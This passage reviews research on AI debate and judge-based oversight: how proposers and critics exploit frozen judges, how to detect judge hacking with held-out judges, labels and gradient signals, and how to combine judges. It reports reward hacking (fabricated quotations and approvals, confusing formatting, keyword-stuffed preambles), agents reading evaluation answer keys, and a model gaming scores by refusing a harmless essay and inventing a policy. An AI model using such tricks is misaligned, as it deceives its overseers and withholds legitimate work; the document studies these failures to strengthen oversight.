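The Google DeepMind team argues that a dishonest critic is tolerable because, after training, users see only the proposer's solution and not the critic's speeches. The team compares the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, who should make the best available case whatever the facts. The Qwen result fits this view, since answers improved while the judge was getting worse.

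A critic that bullies the judge into rejecting more solutions can weaken the proposer's training signal. Suppose the proposer earns a reward of 1 for each accepted solution, half of its solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5, so a correct solution earns 0.3 above average and a wrong one 0.3 below. If the critic cuts acceptance to 30% and 10%, the average falls to 0.2, and a correct solution earns only 0.1 above it. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward, so the overall drop in acceptance cancels out. The proposer still learns to be correct, but from a signal a third as strong.

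Hacking by the proposer does more harm than hacking by the critic because it directly rewards the wrong behavior. If an invented approval raises acceptance from 20% to 90%, the proposer gets more reward for adding one than for solving the problem. A critic that hacks the judge lowers the reward for all answers, but the proposer still has an incentive to be right until the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers closes. If the judge rejects nearly every answer, right or wrong, the proposer has nothing left to learn from. This plausibly happened when Kenton and colleagues left critiques unlimited. A rising wrongful rejection rate is therefore tolerable only while the judge still accepts correct answers clearly more often than wrong ones.

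One test by Kenton and colleagues supports the tolerant view within those bounds. They told both players to mislead a weakened judge, asking the proposer for wrong answers and the critic for arguments that would lead to the wrong verdict. The proposer soon ignored its instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and it reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse.

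The tolerant view has a weakness that doesn't show up in mathematics, where researchers had an answer key and could see that answers were improving. Without a key, they would see only that the judge was rejecting more answers, which could mean that the critic was bluffing or that the proposer was getting worse. The verdicts would also be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer after training.

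Discarding the critic's speeches doesn't remove what the model learned from making them, because the same weights play both roles in these experiments. The Google DeepMind team's main hope for debate is that it will prevent a model from being rewarded for bad behaviour that later spreads to other situations. A critic that wins with a fabricated quotation is being rewarded for that kind of behaviour. Whether the habit spreads to the proposer is unknown, because final-answer accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Using separate weights for the two players would reduce the risk but require twice the memory. A check that needs fewer resources would be to test the trained proposer on unrelated tasks for invented quotations and false claims.

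## Why an unchanged judge becomes less accurate as arguments change

A frozen judge's error rate is an average over the transcripts it reads, so it can change as the debaters do. Let e(t) be the probability that the judge gives the wrong verdict on transcript t, and let D(k) be the distribution of transcripts that checkpoint k produces. Then

error rate at checkpoint k = E[e(t)], where t ~ D(k)

E is an average over the debaters' current output. Freezing the judge fixes e, but D(k) can still change. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of debates that depend on a simple calculation and 35% of those that depend on a subtle definition. If 90% of early debates depend on a calculation and the rest on a definition, the judge errs 12.5% of the time. If the share of calculation debates later falls to 40%, it errs 25% of the time.

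### Ordinary shift and selection

Ordinary shift is a change in the mix of transcripts that is unrelated to the judge's mistakes. For example, debaters may write longer arguments, adopt a new style or raise more advanced points because they have learned more mathematics. Under selection, arguments become common because the judge errs on them.

A short formula connects the two. Let w(t) be the number of times more often the later debaters produce a transcript than the early ones did. Over the early debates, w averages 1, and

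later error rate = early error rate + Cov(w, e)

The covariance is positive when the transcripts that became more common are the ones the judge tends to get wrong. The formula covers only transcripts that the early debaters could have produced, however rarely. Ordinary shift can raise or lower the covariance, and clearer arguments may well make the judge's work easier. Selection by the proposer raises it on wrong answers, because the proposer is rewarded when the judge mistakenly accepts them. Selection by the critic raises it on correct answers, because the critic gains when the judge mistakenly rejects them. An opponent can still help, because on wrong answers the critic gains from a correct verdict.

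Selection can make a fixed judge accept wrong solutions more often, even without a new style of argument. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of accepting each wrong solution, independently of the others. A model writes four wrong solutions and submits one that the judge accepts, if there is one. The chance that the judge accepts a wrong solution is now 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%, almost triple the original rate, although the untrained model could have written all four.

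### Judges that meet newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a change in the answering models affects judges when none of those models has trained against them. They fine-tuned judges to compare two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, both written by the same model. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

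Singh and colleagues tried three base models and three training methods. In every case, the judge trained on weak models' answers was less accurate on strong models' answers. Both groups of models answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the drop, but the strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

Judges were also usually best on the kind of answer they had been trained on, which suggests that unfamiliarity was at least part of the cause. When judging strong models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat those trained on weak models' answers by up to 7.6 points. On the mathematics problems, all but one of the judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers, even though the mistakes there should, if anything, have been easier to catch.

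Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. Anyone who changes the questions and the debaters at the same time will therefore struggle to tell which change affected the judge's accuracy.

These judges were trained on a fairly narrow set of examples and read pairs of answers, with no debate. A prompted general model, like the one Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, may be less affected by this kind of shift. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues tuned on transcripts from earlier studies is more similar to these judges.

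### How to tell them apart

A researcher with an answer key can separate ordinary shift from selection by training a second proposer on the key instead of the judge's verdicts. The frozen judge then scores transcripts of both proposers debating the same critic. Ordinary shift affects both, because both have become stronger and changed their style, but training rewarded only the verdict-trained proposer for exploiting the judge's errors. If the judge's error rate rises from 15% to 19% with the key-trained proposer and to 31% with the verdict-trained one, roughly 4 points come from ordinary shift and 12 from selection.

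This works only if the two proposers are about equally accurate and write at similar length. Otherwise, the judge may be reading harder material from one of them. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on true answers, so a comparison with their runs without a critic would need little more than extra verdicts.

Retraining can also help distinguish the two explanations. A copy of the judge retrained on labelled recent debates should improve under either one. If the debaters then train against the improved copy and the errors soon return in a new form, debater training is probably selecting for them.

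### Choosing well without choosing the best

Quantilization controls how hard a player optimises, which helps in studying selection. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised it for situations where a score leaves out something important, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

A maximiser always picks the option with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the things a person might plausibly do, and ranks those options by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

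No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any cost that is never negative, including one that the score misses entirely, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

If five of 1,000 equally likely arguments contain a trick that fools the judge, a random choice uses a trick 0.5% of the time. With q = 0.1, the player picks at random from the best 100, so it uses a trick at most 5% of the time, even if all five rank at the top. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best ten and may use a trick 50% of the time. A maximiser may use one every time.

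The bound's usefulness depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* adds that the method is useful when some fairly common options are substantially better than average, and that otherwise it is better to copy the trusted distribution.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, because an argument can win only if the model generates it. Long reinforcement learning runs don't have this limit. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the invented approvals ended up in almost every solution.

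The bound is also weaker for debates because they involve several moves. If a player makes two speeches with q = 0.1 each time, a particular pair of speeches can become up to 100 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, but assumes a form of independence between costs. This assumption is doubtful for debate, because the effect of a second speech usually depends on the first.

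### Perfect players against a frozen judge

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) uses this control in an improved version of Irving and colleagues' experiment with hidden pixels. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and trained a small classifier to recognise the image from four cells chosen at random. They froze the classifier and used it as the judge, and players who could see the whole image chose which four cells it saw.

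The players were search programs, not trained models. At full strength, the consultant checked all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and chose the class and cells that made the judge most confident. In debate, a proposer named a class and took turns with a critic revealing cells. The proposer tried to raise the judge's confidence in that class while the critic tried to lower it, and both played perfectly.

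The researchers weakened the players by making them choose at random from the best fraction of their options. The weakest consultant named the class that the judge favoured on average over all the sets of cells, then showed a random set. For example, if four cells in a handwritten 7 happen to look like part of a 1, the average over all the sets still favours 7, but a strong enough consultant finds those four cells and answers 1.

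The researchers used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset by removing the simplest statistical differences between classes. The figures below are the percentage of the player's chosen answers that were correct. When there is a critic, this is proposer accuracy.

| Images | Weakest player (average over all sets) | Consultant at full strength | Four-turn debate at full strength | Classifier that sees the whole image |
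|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. The judge, the images and the number of cells stayed the same, so selection caused the fall. With a critic, accuracy at full strength stayed within about 4 points of where it started.

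The critic prevented the damage but added little else. Even at the best player strength for each dataset, debate between equally strong players beat the simple average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. There was plenty of room to do better, since the same judge, given the four most helpful cells for each image, came within 2.3 points of the classifier that had all the information.

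On the whitened digits, the judge's own accuracy rose from 58.0% with random cells to 79.5% as the consultant found more informative ones, then fell to 72.0% at full strength. Comparing only the start and the end would show a 14-point improvement, even though the consultant's answers had become 23 points less accurate. The two accuracies start far apart because the weakest consultant bases its answer on every set of cells, but the judge sees only one set.

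For this reason, the researchers treat the accuracy of the chosen answer as the main result. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) also argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. The two measures diverged again when the critic was stronger than the proposer. The stronger critic made the proposer's answers slightly more accurate on most datasets but the judge less accurate, much as in the Qwen experiment with language models.

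### Letting the judge learn from chosen evidence

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers trained the judge on the evidence the players chose. At each step, the players searched for their best cells against the current judge, and the judge then learned from the image's true label. The players searched at most 1,296 options per image, rather than all of them, to reduce computation.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could also see the class that the proposer had named. On the digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and two-turn debate reached between 93.4% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the whitened clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% and two-turn debate between 75.4% and 76.2%. Four-turn debate was several points worse on both, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In a separate run on the photographs, two-turn debate reached 46.0% to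 consultancy's 44.9%, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

On the whitened clothing, the consultant went from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with a trained one. Some of this gain might come from the consultant's more limited search in the trained-judge run, since a weaker consultant had also done better against the frozen judge. But while more search had hurt against a frozen judge, it helped in a related set of runs with trained judges, where a consultant that searched 324 sets of cells reached 73.6% and one that searched 1,296 reached 76.6%.

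The trained judge mostly learned to accept the proposer's answer, while penalising claims that the visible cells contradicted. To test whether it used the structure of the debate, the researchers trained other judges on the same cells without showing which player had revealed them. This lowered accuracy by up to 11.5 points when the judge couldn't see the proposer's answer, but by less than 2 points when it could. The judge that saw the answer apparently made little use of the fact that one player was attacking that answer.

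Training the judge can also make the proposer much less accurate. In another version, the researchers trained the judge only to rule on whether the proposer's answer was correct. With ten of the 13 judges, the proposer's accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes, even though the judge's training error kept falling. A plausible explanation is that once most answers were wrong, the judge could do well by rejecting everything, so the proposer was no longer rewarded for improving. A frozen judge can't develop this habit, because it never learns to expect wrong answers.

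### How much of the benefit belongs to debate

The researchers conclude that a frozen judge can make debate look better than it is. The theoretical case for debate assumes a judge whose only limit is computing power and that accounts for how the players chose their evidence. The frozen classifier was trained on random cells, so it treated deliberately chosen cells as if they were random. The critic helped by keeping the proposer from using the rare sets of cells that fooled this judge. Once the judge was trained on chosen evidence, the critic provided little further benefit.

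On this view, if debate has an advantage only when the judge is frozen, the experiment shows that debate limits exploitation, but not that it lets a weak judge settle harder questions. This applies to most language model experiments so far, including Kenton and colleagues' result that a critic prevented the late decline in accuracy.

However, oversight ultimately rests on human judgement, or on a model that imitates it, and the researchers accept that training can change such a judge only so far without creating new alignment problems. The image judge also learned from the true label at every step, but no such labels exist for the questions on which people most want to use debate. A real judge will keep some of its errors, so a method that stops debaters from exploiting them is valuable even if it does nothing else.

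That reply makes the comparison with consultancy less important than it usually is. If the benefit of debate is that it limits exploitation, it should be compared with simpler ways of doing the same thing, such as stopping training early or making the proposer choose less aggressively. In the image game, averaging the judge over random evidence did about as well as debate, without a critic. This method would often fail with text, because random evidence is seldom informative. The researchers give the example of random lines from a book, which would rarely help answer a specific question about it.

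When experimenters have an answer key, they can measure both benefits by comparing debate and consultancy under one frozen judge, then repeating the comparison with two copies of the judge, one trained on debates and the other on consultancies. If an advantage remains in the second comparison, the original judge's unfamiliarity with chosen evidence can't be the only cause. Anthropic's 2023 judge learned to make better use of debates, but it was compared with judges that saw no arguments, so the result doesn't show whether debate keeps an advantage over consultancy after judges are trained on each.

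### From image cells to language

Selective evidence can very probably mislead judges of text too. Every cell the consultant showed was a genuine part of the image, and the judge was still misled. A debater can do the same with genuine quotations, so the checked quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment rule out forgery but not misleading selection. With language models, stronger optimisation without an opponent has also made answers or verdicts worse, and an opponent has limited the harm.

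The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to language debates. The image players found the judge's worst weakness immediately by searching every option, whereas a language model has to find a weakness by chance before training can reinforce its use. The image players' full-strength play is therefore closer to a worst case for a given judge than to a forecast of a training run. Language debaters can also invent facts and claim authority, which the image players could not do.

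Debate and consultancy tied under trained judges, but this is the result least likely to transfer, because the image game has no arguments. Its judge lacks information, and each cell supplies a little more. In a mathematics debate, the judge can usually read the whole solution but can't check all of it, so a critic who points to the faulty line leaves the judge less to check. The researchers tried to add a minimal kind of argument by letting players attach a one-bit symbol to each cell. The players mostly used the symbols to repeat the proposer's answer, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed. One bit per cell can convey almost no reasoning, so debate may still beat consultancy under a trained judge when the judge's main difficulty is checking an argument.

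## Checking the scores with judges the debaters never met

Researchers can't tell from a frozen judge's verdicts alone that it has become less accurate. Without an answer key, they can get a partial check from a held-out judge, whose verdicts never reach the debaters. Training gives the debaters thousands of chances to learn what sways the training judge, but none with the held-out judge.

### Measuring the gap

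The test uses saved transcripts from several checkpoints. Both judges stay frozen and score the same transcripts, and the researcher compares how often they accept the proposer's answer:

gap at a checkpoint = training judge's acceptance rate − held-out judge's acceptance rate

One judge may be stricter than the other from the start, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. Suppose the training judge accepts 60% of answers at first and the held-out judge accepts 52%. Later they accept 80% and 58%, so the gap has grown from 8 points to 22. The proposer gained 20 points with the training judge and only 6 with the held-out judge, which suggests that much of what it learned works only on the training judge.

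The gap can also grow without any hacking, because a judge with a higher Youden's J responds more to a real improvement. If J is 0.7 for the training judge and 0.3 for the held-out judge, a 20-point rise in proposer accuracy raises their acceptance rates by 14 and 6 points, so the gap grows by 8 points. The held-out judge should therefore be at least as accurate as the training judge on early transcripts.

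In debate, a critic that hacks the training judge lowers that judge's acceptance rate, which can cancel out the increase from a proposer that hacks it too. It's therefore safer to count answers that only the training judge accepts separately from answers that only the held-out judge accepts. In a symmetrical debate, the self-play win rate doesn't change, so researchers need to compare the judges on matches against a fixed early checkpoint.

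The gap can also help date the start of hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, with no critic, to maximize an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a planted feature, such as self-praise. They dated hacking from the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature passed a threshold, and tried 12 pairs of thresholds. On an instruction-following task, every pair put the start of self-praise between steps 478 and 492. For a formatting feature, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443, even though the researchers knew exactly which flaw to look for.

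In that experiment, only the planted flaw could make the scores differ, because the rest of the score was identical. Two real judges differ in many ways at once, so a researcher has to read the transcripts on which they disagree, identify a recurring trick, and count how often it appears at each checkpoint.

### Debaters and consultants in front of a new judge

Arnesen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on trained debaters in 2024. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, modified to read long texts, on debates by people and GPT-4. Then they trained it to persuade their tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. Each debate had two rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's.

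The training method was a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs. Whenever it was the chosen debater's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in that debater across the continuations. Standard DPO uses only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model towards this preference:

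probability of preferring speech 0 to speech 1 = σ(γr₀ − γr₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

With γ = 7, the value used for debate, rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target of σ(1.4) ≈ 80%. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches, drawn from 1,252 questions.

The debaters became better at winning. Based on the tournament ratings, the starting model would be expected to win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint, and the final model 67%. On the 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final debaters than with the starting ones. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge was no more accurate with them than with untrained consultants.

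Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point gain, but 433 pairs of yes-or-no verdicts could not give a p-value that small for a gain of this size. Four points is about 17 questions. Even if all 17 changed from wrong to right and none changed back, a simple sign test would give p ≈ 0.000015. The calculation must therefore have used more information, such as repeated debates or verdicts from other checkpoints. If it treated several debates on the same question as independent, the reported p-value is too small.

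The average accuracies suggest why debate did better than consultancy:

| Format | Judge accuracy, all checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from judges hearing a case for each answer, and only the remaining two points could have come from rebuttal or from training with an opponent. One-round debates, which had no rebuttal, produced equally accurate verdicts.

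Training with an opponent seemed to produce better habits. The final debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model. The consultants quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of what they quoted had already appeared in their first.

Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which they hadn't tuned, judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debater checkpoints and 0.51 for the consultants. They concluded that debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what appealed to one particular judge.

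### What the correlations leave open

A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not whether they match in level or scale. If three checkpoints win 31%, 50% and 67% of debates under the training judge and 49%, 50% and 51% under another, the correlation is almost exactly 1, even though the win rate rises by 36 points under the first judge and only 2 under the second. Win rates also include debates won by arguing for the wrong answer, so two judges that are both too easily persuaded by confident quotations would agree closely and could both be wrong.

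A correlation computed from only a few checkpoints also has a wide margin of error. With six independent checkpoints, for example, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.51 to 0.93, and one of 0.98 has an interval from about 0.82 to 1.00. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

The contrast between debaters and consultants may partly reflect how much each group improved. The debaters' win rates ranged over 36 points, while the consultants' rose from 36% to about 50%. Random error lowers a correlation more when the true win rates vary less. For example, if the error in the second judge's scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.92 for true win rates with a standard deviation of 12 points, but about 0.71 for those with a standard deviation of 5. GPT-4o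 may also have agreed with most consultants whatever they said, as GPT-4-Turbo did before its tuning, which would make the consultants' scores vary even less.

The two judges also came from the same company and probably shared some errors. Checking GPT-4o's verdicts against the answer key, to see whether it judges early or late debaters more accurately, would test the idea more directly than comparing win rates.

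### When the held-out judge makes the same mistakes

The closest newer tests train a single model with no critic, so they apply to debate only by analogy. They show that a judge not used in training can still give high scores to outputs it should mark down.

Zhou had judges from other model families score the small Qwen model's answers from before and after it trained on its own verdicts. A Google Gemma judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers from before training and 92% of those from after. A Llama judge accepted 48% and 57%, respectively.

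Zhou's error rates imply that the Qwen judge approved about 72% of all answers before training and 92% afterwards, while Gemma, as a held-out judge, would have approved about 81% and then 93%. The final one-point gap would have been reassuring, and both judges' scores would have indicated improvement, although the model's true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Llama would have given a better warning, but nobody could have known beforehand which judge to choose.

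Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores from 0 to 9 that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave. They then used the small models as training judges and kept the large one as the held-out judge.

Some training judges gave a score immediately. Models trained against them eventually received close to the maximum score from the training judge, while the held-out judge's scores rose and then fell. The test is meant to detect this growing gap. Other training judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained against those received high scores from both judges.

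The outputs that both judges scored highly were worthless. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned the request. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the held-out judge's prompt several times to target the strategy, but the judge still missed it. On a public benchmark's creative writing tasks, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

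The reasoning judges had learned from the held-out judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained them without that reasoning, models exploited the training judge but no longer scored well with the held-out one. A training judge that closely imitates the held-out judge probably shares its weaknesses and can be fooled by the same tricks. Researchers therefore need to know how both judges were trained before treating agreement between them as evidence.

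### How a held-out judge stops being held out

A judge can influence debaters without supplying any reward. A researcher who saves 20 checkpoints and keeps the one that the held-out judge scores highest is optimising against that judge, as is one who uses its scores to choose prompts, learning rates or word limits. In the system that Wahi describes, a model that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's scores found that the judge gave higher scores for certain keywords. It added an instruction to begin every explanation with a set preamble full of them.

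Part of the damage is ordinary luck. Take 433 questions, the number in Arnesen and colleagues' test, and a true accuracy of 77%. The standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 433) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points

If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average score 1.87 standard errors above its true accuracy. That is 3.8 points, nearly as much as the gain from debate training in that experiment. Arnesen and colleagues compared the final model with the starting one, so their result doesn't depend on picking the highest-scoring checkpoint.

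Scoring every checkpoint on the same questions makes their errors similar, so the highest score is less inflated. If verdicts on 12% of questions differ between any two checkpoints, the highest-scoring of 20 looks about 2.2 points better than it is.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained single models against frozen judges and checked their accuracy on 200 questions at 20 to 25 checkpoints in each run. The standard error was about 3.4 points. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the largest average gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 points, which Wang rightly doesn't count as an improvement. When the reward came from the true answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. Wang measured that gain on 500 questions at the end of the run, so it didn't depend on picking the best checkpoint.

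Kenton and colleagues used the same validation answers to find each run's peak and to measure its accuracy there, so their peak figures are probably slightly too high. The effect may be larger for debate, because a run that stays level near its peak has more checkpoints with similar accuracy, any of which could score highest by chance. Finding the peak with half of the questions and measuring it with the other half would remove the problem.

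*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse test data more safely by putting a program between the researcher and the protected data. In a debate experiment, the researcher would have one set of questions for everyday use and a second, hidden set. When the researcher asks for a score, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the everyday score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the researcher needs new questions.

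In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The system announces a new score only when it beats the best announced score by more than a set step, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the step is 4 points and the best announced accuracy is 76%. If a checkpoint scores 79%, the announced score stays at 76%, but if it scores 81%, the system announces 80%. The researcher therefore can't use the announced scores to pursue small gains that come from luck.

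The formal guarantee is weak for small test sets. Up to a constant factor, it limits the error of the announced best score to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions. With 20 checkpoints and 433 questions, that is about 0.28, or 28 points. The rule is still useful at this size, but researchers can't rely on the guarantee.

Both methods protect against luck in the choice of questions but not against the judge's own errors. If a researcher picks the checkpoint that best exploits the held-out judge, that checkpoint will also score well with the same judge on fresh questions. To avoid this, the researcher can use one held-out judge for decisions during the run and another, with its own questions, for a single final measurement. A simpler solution is to decide before the run which checkpoint to report.

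### Warning signs that need no labels

Some signs of trouble appear in the training records. One is that the judge's explanations get shorter, which happened alongside hacking in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its replies got shorter in every format, including the one with a rebuttal, where the judge still attended to the mathematical details. So shorter explanations are a reason to read some of them, but they don't show that anything is wrong. Researchers can also measure the repetition in each speech, which rose among Arnesen and colleagues' consultants.

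Another sign is the gradient norm. The gradient is the change in the model's weights that would raise the reward fastest, and its norm measures how steep that rise is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often takes a model to a narrow peak in the reward. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing should be about equally good, so if one scores much higher because of its formatting, the judge must be wrong about at least one of them. Such jumps in score make the reward steep.

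Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics against a slightly larger judge, with no critic. This judge could see the correct answer, which a debate judge can't. The judge's scores climbed while the model's true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, because the model had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as the model began to exploit the judge. When they penalised large gradients, the model reached 41% accuracy, compared with 21% without the penalty.

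The gradient norm can raise false alarms and can also miss hacking. In a separate summarisation experiment, it also jumped when the reward was rising quickly, then fell as training settled. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it might stay low if the judge is wrong about a whole region of similar answers. This could easily happen late in a run. If every solution contains a trick and the judge accepts them all, an algorithm that compares each reward with the group's average has no differences to learn from, so the gradient shrinks almost to nothing even though the hacking is complete.

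Penalising the gradient norm also makes it less useful as an alarm, because training then keeps it low directly. Nobody has published a test of this alarm on debaters. The two players often share one set of weights, and each faces a changing opponent, so researchers would at least need to record the norm separately for the proposer and the critic.

An alarm doesn't always mean training should stop. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, judge hacking had begun by the time the accuracy of the model's training answers peaked. Stopping at the first sign of hacking would often have meant missing further gains in accuracy, and measuring those gains requires known answers.

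### Settling the question with a few labels

A small labelled set is enough to detect large failures. Zhou used 128 questions to track five rounds of training, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points at an accuracy of 20%. That was precise enough to show that a judge approving about 90% of answers was badly wrong. Detecting a decline of a few points takes many more questions.

It's tempting to spend the labels on answers about which the two judges disagree, but shared errors are among the answers that both accept. Suppose a checkpoint produces 1,000 answers and the researcher can afford 150 labels:

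| Verdicts | Answers | Labelled | Correct among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| The judges disagree | 200 | 30 | 12 |
| Both judges reject | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The researcher picks answers at random within each group and weights the results by the group's size:

proposer accuracy ≈ 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.65

The standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 3.9 for 150 answers picked at random from the whole set. The sample also suggests that about 140 wrong answers got past both judges. The gap between the judges can't reveal those errors.

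Like a held-out judge, the labelled questions become less reliable with use, so the researcher should add new ones regularly and retire any that have influenced a decision. The researcher also has to keep the models from accessing the answers. In early runs of Wahi's system, agents with file system access could find saved results from previous evaluations, and some read the answer key.

Researchers also need to generate the labelled answers the same way users will. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, but they can instead pick the most likely word every time. In two of Wang's combinations of model and judge, accuracy with random sampling rose by 13 and 23 points in the first 50 steps. When the models always picked the most likely word, accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The models had mostly become more consistent in giving the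 answers they already favoured. A researcher who checked only the random samples would have mistaken that consistency for new mathematical skill.

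## Combining, rotating and replacing judges

When a held-out judge or a labelled sample shows that debaters are exploiting the training judge, an obvious remedy is to add more judges. A trick that works on one judge may fail on another, so a debater that has to persuade several has fewer weaknesses to exploit. How much this helps depends on how researchers combine the verdicts and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

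### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose three frozen judges each estimate the probability that a proposer's answer is correct. The table shows invented scores for five answers and the reward each answer would get under four rules. Under the majority rule, any score above 0.5 is a vote to accept. The last column gives the mean of the three scores minus their standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement.

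| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Majority | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Correct, but C can't follow it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, with a trick that fools A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Wrong, with a trick that fools A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
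| Wrong, with a trick that fools everyone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Under the mean, fooling one judge still raises the reward. Majority voting gives nothing for fooling one judge but full reward for fooling two. The minimum and the penalty discourage both tricks, but they also penalize a correct answer that one judge can't follow, giving it less reward than the wrong answer that fools two judges. The trick that fools every judge gets the highest reward under every rule, because the scores contain no sign of it.

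In debate, the critic's reward is 1 − r. If r is the lowest of the three scores, the critic's reward depends only on the judge it has persuaded most, so it can win by bluffing a single judge. The disagreement penalty has a similar flaw, since the critic gains whenever it splits the panel. Both rules guard against the proposer's tricks by making the critic's tricks more rewarding, which makes them a poor choice when critics have already learned to bluff. The mean and the majority vote treat the two players alike.

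### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tested these rules on reward models used to train a single language model, with no critic. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reused Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" model stands in for human preferences. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised a language model against the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to simulate disagreement between human raters.

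With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented the late fall in true quality. The mean prevented it only when the labels were clean. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the fall, which noticeably lowered quality.

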